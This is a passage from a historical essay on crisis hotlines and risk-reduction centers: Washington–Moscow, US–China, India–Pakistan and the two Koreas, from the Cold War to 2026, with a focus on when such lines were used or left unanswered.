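| Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, 1974 | Messages between Nixon and Brezhnev | Popular lists, at least one of which has the wrong year |
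| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | A protest from President Jimmy Carter | Carter's own claim |
| Fear of a Soviet invasion of Poland, 1981 | Not specified | Lists only |
| Israel's invasion of Lebanon, 1982 | Not specified | Lists only |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Not specified | Lists only |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Not specified | Lists only |
| Aftermath of the Iraq war, 2003 | Not specified | Lists only |

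The two best-attested cases in the table have little to do with preventing accidents. In 1971 the Soviet Union was backing India, and the Nixon administration leaned towards Pakistan. Kissinger wrote that he and Haig drafted a hotline message "to keep up the pressure", and Miller points out that this is not what the creators of the link had in mind. Burr, however, describes the messages of 23 October 1973 as the first use of the hotline since the previous Middle East war, which would rule out any use in 1971. Kissinger was there, so Burr probably overlooked the 1971 message.

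Carter said his message about Afghanistan was the toughest he sent as president. He sent it after Soviet troops had invaded, so it could not have prevented a misunderstanding about whether they would. He may have chosen the hotline for emphasis, as Brezhnev perhaps had in 1973. Using the link this way makes a protest harder to ignore, but doing so often will make later messages seem less exceptional.

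Popular histories tend to make these exchanges sound more reassuring. One anniversary article, *In Case of Emergency the Washington Moscow Hotline Turns 50*, says Nixon and Brezhnev used the link to ease tension in 1971, in 1973 and over Cyprus, a crisis it wrongly dates to 1973. It also describes a tense "conversation" between Brezhnev and Carter, although the link carried only text.

It isn't clear how much the hotline mattered for the later entries in lists of its uses. By 1991 the two leaders also had a secure telephone line, so a hotline message could have been a formality alongside a call. Some lists include news of Apollo 8, the American flight around the Moon in 1968, so a listed use doesn't prove that there was a crisis.

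### Silence in 1983

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. US-Soviet relations were already terrible, and some Soviet officials apparently feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. Neither the US nor the Soviet government is known to have sent a hotline message about it.

The hotline was supposed to correct this kind of misreading, but each side had a reason not to write. A Soviet leader who suspected a surprise attack could not have trusted the answer, and asking would have revealed his suspicions. The Americans knew that they were only holding an exercise, and seem not to have realised at the time how it looked from Moscow or that they had anything to explain.

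Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and the American government has made their work harder. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* reports that the State Department removed 15 declassified pages about it from a volume of its official history. Tom Blanton, the archive's director, compared this to Soviet censors going through libraries with razor blades.

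### What the cases can prove

Perhaps a dozen uses of the hotline in crises were reported over these forty years, but enough messages are available to follow what happened only for 1967 and 1973. Neither government has published an official list. Some of the rules have also been secret. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, the two countries signed a protocol in September 1976 that updated the 1971 revision of the hotline agreement, and it may have stayed entirely secret for years. Governments can also keep information secret after there is no longer any reason to. The National Security Archive found that the Air Force had blacked out the 1973 DEFCON 3 alert from a history it released in 2009, although the alert had been on the radio within hours.

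The hardest problem in judging the hotline's effect is that nobody can rerun a crisis without it, and more documents would not solve that. The October 1973 crisis ended peacefully with almost no help from the hotline, and perhaps the 1967 crisis would also have ended peacefully with so little help. Leaders also tend to use a hotline when matters are already bad, so a simple comparison of crises with and without its use could make a useful link look dangerous.

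Founders Pledge, which advises donors on where to give, reached much the same view in its own review. It found a clear rationale for hotlines but very little empirical evidence that they work. It sorted the 1967 messages by purpose and classed about 86 per cent as crisis management, 5 per cent as threats and the rest as mixed or unclear. The 5 per cent is a single message, but the low share offers limited reassurance because one threat can matter more than a dozen polite updates about the Security Council.

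The review also warned against treating the spread of hotlines as proof of their value, since governments may want one for prestige or because it is easy to agree on. Official praise is weak evidence too. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, called the link "invaluable" in major crises, but his department ran the American end. The reviewers suggested war games in which some players have a hotline and others do not, and knew of nobody who had tried this.

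On 28 December 1984 a stray Soviet missile came down in Finland. By some accounts it had seemed to be heading for Hamburg, and Moscow used the hotline to tell Washington that the launch was a mistake. Founders Pledge found little historical evidence for the story. If historians could establish it, it would be strong evidence, because Moscow would have been reporting on its own weapon in almost exactly the case that the 1971 accidents agreement covers.

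Miller replies to such doubts that the hotline is an insurance policy, worth having even if it may never be needed. A simple calculation shows the appeal of this argument. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people and that the hotline reduces the chance of one by one in a million each year. It would then save an average of 100 lives a year, for the price of some computers, satellite time and a few dozen staff. Historians could not detect such a small effect in a dozen crises, so the lack of proof gives little reason to doubt the hotline's value.

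The same arithmetic also applies to harm, though. If fast threats and misleading answers raise the yearly risk by one in a million, the link causes a hundred deaths a year on average, and the historical record couldn't show that either. The insurance argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that a hotline does more good than harm.

There is fairly good reason to think the hotline helps a government explain an accident more than it helps one threaten a rival. Governments rarely lack other ways to make threats. In 1973, the Soviet embassy delivered Brezhnev's most alarming letter by telephone, and the United States responded by putting its forces on alert. Both could have happened without the hotline. A government trying to explain an accident, however, needs an answer from someone with authority within minutes, and it may find that its ambassador is asleep or its usual lines are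 down.

That reasoning is a stronger argument for keeping the existing link than for building new ones everywhere. Founders Pledge thought hotlines could be most valuable for limiting or ending a nuclear war, which the present equipment might not survive. It advised donors against paying for more hotlines between the major powers, most of which already had them. It thought donors should first find out whether the links work and why some governments do not answer, and only then pay to make the equipment tougher.

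## The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers since 1987

Leaders use the hotline only when they see a reason to, and nobody in Washington saw one during the Able Archer exercise of 1983. An office whose job was to announce exercises would have notified Moscow anyway, without having to guess how the exercise looked to the Soviets.

The leaders' link was also a poor way to pass on technical detail, such as the planned path of a test missile. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Blechman and Krepon (1986) further complained that no institution in either country had the specific job of reducing nuclear risks, so officials kept setting the subject aside for more pressing business. They and others wanted a permanently staffed office in each capital, and these offices became the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs).

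### The senators' plan

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson introduced an amendment requiring the Defense Department to study ways of avoiding a nuclear confrontation, including a "crisis control center". Weinberger, the defence secretary, replied in April 1983 with four smaller proposals: fax machines for the hotline, a link between the two countries' military staffs, faster lines from each government to its embassy in the other's capital, and an international agreement to consult if terrorists were involved in a nuclear incident. The Soviets were willing to discuss the fax machines but were unenthusiastic about the military and embassy links.

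Weinberger's Defense Department thought it too early to propose a joint center. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), the department feared that the Soviets would use one for spying and disinformation, and that it would add a "cumbersome, extra layer" just when speed mattered most. The department also feared giving Moscow an automatic right to discuss any crisis, including those that Soviet involvement would make worse. Kissinger had faced that problem in October 1973, when he was trying to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt.

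Nunn and Warner set up their own working group, made up largely of former officials and retired officers. Its members included Brent Scowcroft, who was Kissinger's deputy during the 1973 alert, and William Perry. Perry had experienced a false alarm in which a computer fault at NORAD produced a warning of a large Soviet missile attack. CISAC's *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center* records that he drew on this experience to argue for a joint center.

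In November 1983 the group proposed centers in Washington and Moscow that would operate day and night, with direct lines to each other and to their own political and military leaders. Liaison officers from each country would work in the other's center, as a first step towards a joint staff. The Senate resolution that followed suggested that the two staffs explain military activities that might look threatening in a crisis, stay in close contact if a third party made a nuclear threat, and hold continuing discussions of nuclear doctrine.

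Scholars at Harvard went further. The American arms control agency asked them for a study in 1982, and William Ury and Richard Smoke delivered it in 1984, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Study Group At Law School Drafts Plan To Deter War*. *Beyond the Hotline* (Ury, 1985) described a single center, half in Moscow and half in Washington, where American and Soviet experts would work around the clock and talk by teleconference.

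By 1986 Blechman, who had belonged to the senators' group, had scaled back his aims. He and Krepon wanted each country to staff its own center. The centers would begin as a clearing house for information, and liaison officers from the other side's embassy would visit under escort. In an emergency such as the destruction of a nuclear power station, the centers would put technical experts in touch with each other. Blechman and Krepon thought it unwise to use the centers to settle disputes, which they left to diplomats and the hotline. They hoped the technical work would continue even when relations between the two governments were bad.

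### What the two governments agreed

At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed only to have experts study the idea of nuclear risk reduction centers. The experts met informally in May and August 1986. At their second summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, the leaders approved formal negotiations, which were held in Geneva in January and May 1987. Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement at the White House on 15 September 1987, without Gorbachev present and before the third summit.

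In the US State Department's text of the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, each government promises to set up and control a center in its own capital and to staff it as it sees fit. At first the centers had to carry only two kinds of message, both missile launch notices that the countries already had to give each other under the 1971 accidents agreement and a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Either government could send other messages as a gesture of good will, and the two governments could add to the list of required messages as they signed new treaties. According to the State Department's commentary, the centers have no crisis-management role.

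The Americans had suggested various roles for the centers, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters, according to CIA reports cited in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). Some American commentators instead suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. The negotiators had also explored a joint staff. They dropped the idea because each center would contain sensitive military communications equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*. The Pentagon probably did not regret that decision, given what it had written about Soviet spying in 1983.

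The two countries tried again in June 2000, when they were on much better terms. They agreed to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share what each country's early-warning system had detected. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project stalled over funding, tax, legal liability and American missile defence. Negotiators were still discussing it ten years later, and it never opened. So Cold War suspicion can't be the only reason a joint staff is harder to arrange than an exchange of forms.

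### One launch, from notice to impact

The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence, so American notices go straight to the Russian military. State Department officers staff the Washington center 24 hours a day and can translate from Russian, French, German, Spanish and Italian. The centers first communicated by satellite fax, using the same kind of equipment as the hotline. Each side encrypted the pages with random data on floppy disks, which its embassy delivered to the other side. As on the hotline, each side writes in its own language. The link now carries e-mail with attachments.

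If the Russian navy plans to test a missile from a submarine in the Barents Sea to a range in Kamchatka, on Russia's Pacific coast, Russia must notify Washington at least 24 hours in advance under the *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Federation of American Scientists, 1988). It must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. Russia can simply name the sea as the launch area, so it doesn't have to reveal the submarine's position. It must give coordinates for the impact area, but can make that area as large as it likes.

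An officer in Moscow fills in the agreed form and sends it. In Washington, a communications officer hands it to a watch officer, who translates it and drafts a cable. After a superior checks the cable, the watch officer sends it to other State Department offices and to the National Military Command Center, the part of the Pentagon that also houses the hotline terminal. Jonathan Winward, a watch officer, explained these steps in a State Department video transcribed by the blog Brandt's Random Government Press Releases. Nobody needs to consult a minister, because the two governments settled the format and the authority to send it long ago.

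Bad weather then delays the test until Thursday. The Russians don't have to send another notice, because the first is valid for four days. They could also cancel the test without telling Washington. On Thursday an American satellite detects the launch. The officers on duty know to expect a missile from the Barents Sea that week, and they can see whether it is heading for Kamchatka. A false notice would gain an attacker very little, since radar would soon show missiles flying the wrong way.

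A 1989 agreement requires each country to give at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise a year involving heavy bombers (summarised in Nonproarchive's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, 1990). The rule would probably not have covered a NATO exercise such as Able Archer.

Most of the centers' work came from arms control treaties, which required the two countries to report changes to their arsenals. The centers began regular service on 1 April 1988. By the end of that year they had exchanged 1,800 messages, nearly all about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. These figures come from the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, produced another 1,800 messages by the end of 2011, on subjects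 such as inspections, bomber flights and the destruction of old missiles.

The American center's director, Jody Daniel, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov detailed figures for 2017 to 2022. The last column below adds up all the center's notifications, including those to and from other countries.

| Year | New START, from Russia | New START, to Russia | All agreements, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
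| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 | About 6,300 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 | About 6,200 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 | About 6,600 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 | About 5,100 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 | About 4,200 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 | About 5,000 |

Part of the fall in traffic after 2019 is due to the United States leaving the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in November 2020. New START traffic rose in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

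### Practice, and noticing silence

Gottemoeller negotiated New START and later oversaw the American center, so she has a stake in its reputation. She and Zhukov concede that a large number of messages does not prove that the risk of war has fallen, but they argue that the centers make communication predictable because someone always receives the message and quickly passes it to the right agencies.

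The officers test the line every two hours, as the hotline's operators do. The hotline's test messages reach only the operators and translators, but treaty notices also give practice to the people who must check, forward and act on them. If the cable to the Pentagon goes to the wrong desk, someone has a good chance of finding out when the notice is about a routine bomber flight rather than in a crisis.

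An incident in January 1995 shows what can go wrong at that stage. Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry in advance that they would launch a research rocket, but for reasons that remain unknown, the notice never reached the Defence Ministry or the early-warning crews. When the crews detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian center would have arrived. It would have started in the Defence Ministry, though it would still have had to reach the radar crews.

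Regular traffic also makes silence easier to interpret. Five years without a crisis message on a hotline may only mean that there was no crisis. But staff at a center that normally receives several notices a day will see when the notices stop. If the two-hourly tests are still getting through, the equipment is working, and someone has probably decided to stop sending notices.

The centers can also carry messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, as it had in 1973. A military link at the Pentagon was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had the center tell the Russians about the alert. The message read, "This is not directed at Russia". The State Department's fact sheet describes the alert as the highest level, but the message specified DEFCON 3, which is lower.

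Armitage's message took almost no effort to send and gave the kind of explanation that Kissinger had withheld in 1973. It may also be why popular lists include 11 September among the hotline's uses. It is unclear whether the message prevented a misunderstanding. Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush that day, and he offered help, so he may not have needed the reassurance.

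### Cyber incidents and the warning of 2016

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three ways to communicate about computer security. Their computer emergency response teams would share technical information, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers could pass on messages about cyber incidents. A separate direct line would connect senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin. Any of these might be called a "cyber hotline", which helps explain the confusion over what happened in 2016.

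During the 2016 presidential campaign, American officials concluded that Russia was behind the theft and release of Democratic Party documents, and they worried about hackers probing state election systems. President Barack Obama confronted Putin in China on 5 September. On 7 October, the day the administration publicly blamed Moscow, his national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a written warning. The administration sent another on 31 October, eight days before the election.

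Press reports and a Senate inquiry show that this last message went through the centers under the 2013 arrangement, not over the Direct Communications Link. NBC Philadelphia called the route the "Red Phone", which sounds like the leaders' hotline, but gave its formal name as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center line and explained that it carried e-mail. The New York Times, in a passage quoted by Election Law Blog, reported that the White House had confirmed sending a warning, and it too identified the route as the link between the centers. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2020 volume on its inquiry into Russian interference calls the channel the "cyber hotline" and says nobody had used it before.

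According to wording that a senior official gave NBC, the Americans wrote that "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace" and that they would hold Russia to that standard. Rice told the committee that she did not see the choice of channel as an escalation. The Russians had often objected that Washington did not use the standard official channels, and this message used one. In the White House's view, Obama had already delivered the warning in person in September.

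Each side sent four messages, but only three of the eight had any substance. The Americans supplied further technical details of the hacking. Moscow denied any connection with it and said that some of the same activity had affected Russia too. The administration didn't retaliate until December, after the election. Rice believed that Russia could have done more on election day but had decided not to. She gave American deterrence some of the credit, though she admitted she couldn't be sure. Even if she was right, the message of 31 October was only one of several warnings.

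In 2016 the Americans used the channel to tell the Russians what Russian hackers had done. The message arrived and Moscow answered, but the channel could not settle who was responsible, and Moscow had an obvious reason to deny responsibility. In a launch notice, by contrast, a government reports what its own forces are about to do, and the other side can check by satellite. The centers have also had little practice with messages about cyber incidents. Gottemoeller and Zhukov's figures include only 26 cyber notifications between 2017 and 2022, some exchanged with European partners, compared with nearly 13,000 under New START. In 2021 the American office became the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a name that reflects its wider work.

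### After New START

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Putin placed his nuclear forces on what he called a special duty regime. The United States left its own alert level unchanged and postponed a missile test. Both countries kept sending New START notices for another year. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. The United States continued sending its notices voluntarily until June, hoping to persuade Russia to resume, and then stopped as well.

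New START expired on 5 February 2026, which ended the duty to send most of the messages that the two centers had been exchanging. The agreements on missile launches and strategic exercises are separate from New START and were still in force in May 2026, when Alberque and colleagues published their study. The researchers took the absence of any public accusation as a sign that both governments were complying, but this evidence is indirect because most information about compliance is confidential. A government must give 12 months' notice to leave either agreement, so even a withdrawal announced that summer would not take effect until 2027.

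Russia has also used launch notices during the war. In November 2024 it told the United States that it was about to fire a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Although the notice did not help the people of Dnipro, it presumably made American officers less likely to mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

The armed forces have a separate line. In the first days of the 2022 invasion, US European Command, which runs American forces in Europe, and the Russian Defence Ministry set up a deconfliction line to keep the war from drawing their forces into a clash. Talks between senior commanders had stopped in 2021. In February 2026, on the day New START expired, the two countries announced that they had agreed to resume them. Alberque and colleagues were not yet sure that the talks would achieve much.

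Officials reveal much less about the leaders' hotline. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in 2023 that the communication channels with the United States were tested periodically, but he did not specifically mention the leaders' link. That August the historian Bernd Greiner was asked whether the two presidents had used the hotline since the invasion. He replied, "We don't know," and explained that governments do not disclose such messages (DW, *Ukraine war*, 2023). He doubted that any hotline could help much in this war, and was more worried that ordinary contacts between the two countries' officers and diplomats had almost ceased.

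## Hotlines between other pairs of states

A hotline needs more than two governments in control of their own forces to work reliably. Washington and Moscow met that condition when they agreed on their hotline in 1963, as did several other pairs that set up links later. Yet Washington and Beijing, Delhi and Islamabad, and Seoul and Pyongyang have often failed to answer each other's calls.

### Washington and Beijing

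China and the United States have been agreeing on crisis lines since 1998, two years after a military confrontation in the Taiwan Strait.

| Agreed | Line | Who is meant to speak |
|---|---|---|
| April 1998 | Presidential telephone link | The two presidents |
| February 2008 | Defence telephone link, with video from 2015 | Defence ministers and senior commanders |
| 2015 | Space hotline | Officials worried about collisions and tests in orbit |
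| 2016 | Cybercrime hotline | Officials who deal with hacking |

The two countries also signed an agreement on maritime safety talks in January 1998 and two memoranda in 2014, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on safe behaviour at sea and in the air. In 2020 they added a Crisis Communications Working Group. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) argues that the negotiations have been far more successful than the hotlines. Kurt Campbell, President Joe Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the couple of times Americans had used the hotline, it had "rung in an empty room for hours upon hours".

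The trouble began within about a year of the first agreement. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Bill Clinton wanted to tell his counterpart, Jiang Zemin, that it was an accident, the simplest use Schelling had imagined for a hotline. Jiang refused to take the call for several days. He was in no danger of mistaking the bombing for the start of a war with China, but taking the call quickly might have looked weak when many Chinese did not believe it was an accident and crowds were attacking the American embassy in Beijing.

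### The collision of 2001

On the morning of 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres off Hainan, an island in the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan, where Chinese soldiers detained its crew of 24.

Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral, telephoned the Chinese foreign ministry. According to Freeman and McFarland, the ministry took 12 hours to answer. This was an ordinary diplomatic call, and neither president seems to have tried the link their countries had agreed on three years earlier.

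A Chinese official who answered early could have told Prueher how the crew were and what would happen to them next, because China had the plane, the airfield and the crew. An early answer would not have settled who caused the collision. Each government blamed the other's pilot, and they were still arguing after China released the crew 11 days later, in return for a letter in which the Americans said they were "very sorry" about the Chinese pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

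### The balloon of 2023

In late January 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted into American airspace over Alaska and then crossed much of the United States. China said on 3 February that it was a weather balloon blown off course. The United States said it was spying, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, then tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the defence telephone link.

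Wei refused the call. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The Americans had understood that the link was meant for this sort of incident.

Biden later said that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had been embarrassed because he had not known where the balloon was. If so, Wei might not have had much reliable information to give Austin, at least at first. A government whose armed forces obey it can still be slow to find out what some part of them has done.

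The same link had worked in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officials feared that President Donald Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used it to tell his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, through which the Pentagon had learned of these fears. The Chinese took the call because they wanted to hear what Milley had to say. In 2023 Austin was calling about a Chinese balloon that had entered American airspace and that the United States had already shot down, so Wei could expect complaints and little new information.

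### Why the reply can take days

Freeman and McFarland attribute China's slow replies mainly to how the Chinese state works. American officers fairly far down the chain of command may be able to make decisions as events unfold. In China, orders travel down more easily than information travels up, and a junior official who talks to a foreign government on his own initiative risks being accused of foreign influence. So nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have consulted the relevant parts of the party and state and settled on a response, a process that "may take days if not longer".

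According to Pacific Forum (2022), senior Chinese officers cannot speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until the party's civilian leaders have approved their talking points. The US–China defence telephone link regularly carried routine calls, but apparently nobody used it in 2016 when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The ship's crew acknowledged the Americans' radio requests to return the drone, then ignored them.

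This explanation fits the 12 hours of 2001 well but the balloon incident less well, because the defence ministry publicly gave a reason for turning Austin down. By then somebody with authority had evidently decided not to talk. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China likewise announced that it was cancelling calls between theatre commanders and two sets of military talks. Neither Austin nor Milley could reach his counterpart during that crisis.

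### Seat belts for speeders

Many Chinese officials and strategists distrust hotlines with the United States. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China, and Beijing wants them to leave. Because a hotline makes the patrols safer, they think it also encourages them. Tan Kefei, a defence ministry spokesman, said in 2021 that Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while building up its forces in the region, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported.

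The argument is coherent, since a working hotline would make patrols less risky for the United States. But American patrols continued through the years when Beijing left calls unanswered, so withholding the hotline does not seem to have deterred them much. It has also left Chinese pilots with less protection if a crew misjudges a pass.

Chinese strategists have other reasons for holding back. Some describe crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a leader who explains himself at once loses some of that power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow could be open with each other because they were militarily balanced, while China is still the weaker side. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing values secrecy and the ability to strike back more than reassurance. In 1963, by contrast, the two rivals Schelling described were both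 frightened, and each expected to gain from calming the other. Beijing also tends to regard crisis lines as a distraction from the political disputes that cause crises.

Opinion in China varies. The Carnegie Endowment found that some Chinese scholars valued military exchanges, and an article in China-US Focus calls for both countries to use their hotlines before and during crises, with less advance notice for each call. Hawkins observes in *Don't Blink* that Trump likes to deal with Xi directly, while Xi prefers envoys to work matters out before the leaders speak.

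Freeman and McFarland write that the two superpowers used the Moscow link dozens of times, which is more than the known record supports, so they probably make the link look better than it was. Even so, neither Moscow nor Washington routinely cut the line in protest.

### A memorandum without a signature

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the Chinese and US armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China's list of results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The list also includes the channel for AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, noted that the Chinese statement was light on details.

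The American list of results did not mention the memorandum, according to 愛傳媒's *東海、台海、南海緊張升溫 陸方改變態度將盡快簽署兩軍危機溝通與預防備忘錄* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary. The omission is odd because Washington had for years been the side asking for better military communication. The commentary still predicted that the memorandum would be signed soon. It noted that the American commander in the Pacific, Samuel Paparo, had met the commander of the Chinese forces facing Taiwan a few weeks before the summit, the first such contact in two years.

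Officials from the American and Chinese defence ministries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry confirmed the meeting ten days later, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Neither side mentioned a signing. In mid-November the South China Morning Post reported that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks, according to a Russian summary by Церковный (2026), *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*. The negotiators had hoped to finish before that month's summit in Shenzhen, but no signing appears to have followed.

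Meanwhile, the two navies held their regular maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported. China has usually been willing to negotiate about crisis communication once a crisis is over, so even a signed memorandum would leave open whether anyone would answer a call during the next one.

### India and Pakistan

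India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars. Their most useful hotline connects their armies' directors general of military operations (DGMOs). The armies set it up after the 1971 war, and by custom their officers speak on it every Tuesday, often about shooting across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir.

In February 2021 the two DGMOs agreed to strictly observe a ceasefire along the Line of Control, after India had counted about 5,000 violations in the previous year. The firing almost stopped. More senior officials had reportedly held back-channel talks beforehand, so the generals were probably carrying out a deal those officials had made.

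On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The Tuesday calls continued, and on 29 April India used one to protest about Pakistani firing. Early on 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as militant camps. Three days of air combat, shelling, and drone and missile attacks followed, and by the morning of 10 May each side was attacking the other's air bases.

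India's DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said he had contacted his Pakistani counterpart, Major General Kashif Abdullah, soon after the first strikes to explain them and propose talks. He said the Pakistanis brusquely refused and told him to expect a severe response. Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, similarly said that the Indians had asked to talk and that Pakistan had promised to reply only after hitting back.

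The two sides reached an understanding on the afternoon of 10 May. The table uses Indian time, which is half an hour ahead of Pakistan's. Its first two times come from the Indian foreign ministry.

| Time on 10 May | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37 p.m. | Pakistan's embassy in Delhi asks the Indian foreign ministry to arrange a call between the DGMOs |
| 3:35 p.m. | The DGMOs speak |
| 5 p.m. | Agreed time for both sides to stop firing on land, at sea and in the air |
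| About 5:30 p.m. | Trump announces a ceasefire on social media and says that the United States mediated it |
| About 6 p.m. | India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, confirms that the two sides have agreed to stop |
| Late evening | Misri accuses Pakistan of breaking the agreement, which Pakistan denies |

Officers had been using the hotline every week, but the Indian ministry said the request came through the embassy because the Pakistanis had technical trouble connecting to the line. Ghai was then unavailable until 3:35. Nearly three hours passed between the request and the call, while the two air forces were still fighting.

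The governments still disagree about which side sought the ceasefire. India says that Pakistan asked for the call after Indian strikes on its air bases, and that the two armies agreed to stop without a mediator. Chaudhry said that Pakistan never requested a ceasefire and, at the urging of other countries, was only answering India's earlier approach. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had phoned him that morning to say India was ready to stop. Pakistan thanked Trump for his help, but India has repeatedly denied that he mediated.

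Both versions can be partly true. Each government may have learned from American calls that the other was ready to stop fighting. The DGMOs' line then let two officers with authority over the fighting set the hour of the ceasefire and specify which forces had to observe it, which a statement from Washington could not have done by itself. Ghai later used the line to send a message about the first night's violations, and on 12 May the DGMOs spoke again and agreed to consider reducing the troops along the border.

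A weekly hotline call does not ensure that anyone will report an accident. On 9 March 2022 India fired a missile by mistake, and it flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing near Mian Channu. It had no warhead and killed nobody. India apparently did not use the hotline, and it admitted the error only two days later, after Pakistan had announced the crash. Until then, Pakistan had shown restraint without any explanation from India. Perhaps Indian officers were still finding out what had happened, or perhaps nobody wanted to be the one to admit the mistake.

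An ordinary telephone call can be worse than no call. During the attacks on Mumbai in November 2008, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a threatening call from a man pretending to be India's foreign minister, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. A dedicated line makes that kind of hoax much harder.

### The two Koreas

North and South Korea opened their first telephone line in September 1971, at the border village of Panmunjom. They later added dozens more for their armed forces, ships and officials, and opened one for their leaders in April 2018. When the liaison line is working, South Korean officials call at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. every day, often just to check that someone is there.

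The North has turned these lines off and on for decades, usually to show what it thinks of the South or its American ally.

| Date | What the North did | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Cut the lines | The South had closed a jointly run factory park |
| January 2018 | Answered again | It was preparing to send a team to the Winter Olympics in the South |
| June 2020 | Cut all the lines | Activists in the South were sending leaflets over the border by balloon |
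| July 2021 | Restored them | The two leaders had exchanged letters |
| August 2021 | Stopped answering | The South and the United States were beginning an exercise |
| October 2021 | Answered again | Kim Jong Un, the North's leader, had said he wanted to improve relations |
| April 2023 | Stopped answering | It gave no reason, but more joint exercises were under way |

North Korea has come to use not answering the nine o'clock morning call as a political signal. Doing so takes no effort and, unlike a troop movement, threatens nobody directly. The North can reverse it by answering the phone again. But it also makes the line unavailable just when relations are getting worse.

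In September 2020, North Korean troops found a South Korean fisheries official in their waters, questioned him and shot him about six hours later. South Korean forces were following events from intercepted signals, but the North had cut its hotlines with the South in June, so officials in Seoul could not ask directly for his return. A direct request might not have saved him. Critics in South Korea said the officials could have tried through the United Nations Command, the American-led headquarters that oversees the Korean armistice.

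Three days after the killing, Kim sent an apology to Seoul. The North could evidently get a message through when it wanted to. Something similar happened in July 2025, when the South returned six North Koreans it had rescued at sea. The North still was not answering the South's calls, so Seoul announced the time and place of the handover through the United Nations Command. The North did not reply, but its boats were waiting there.

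### What gets a call answered

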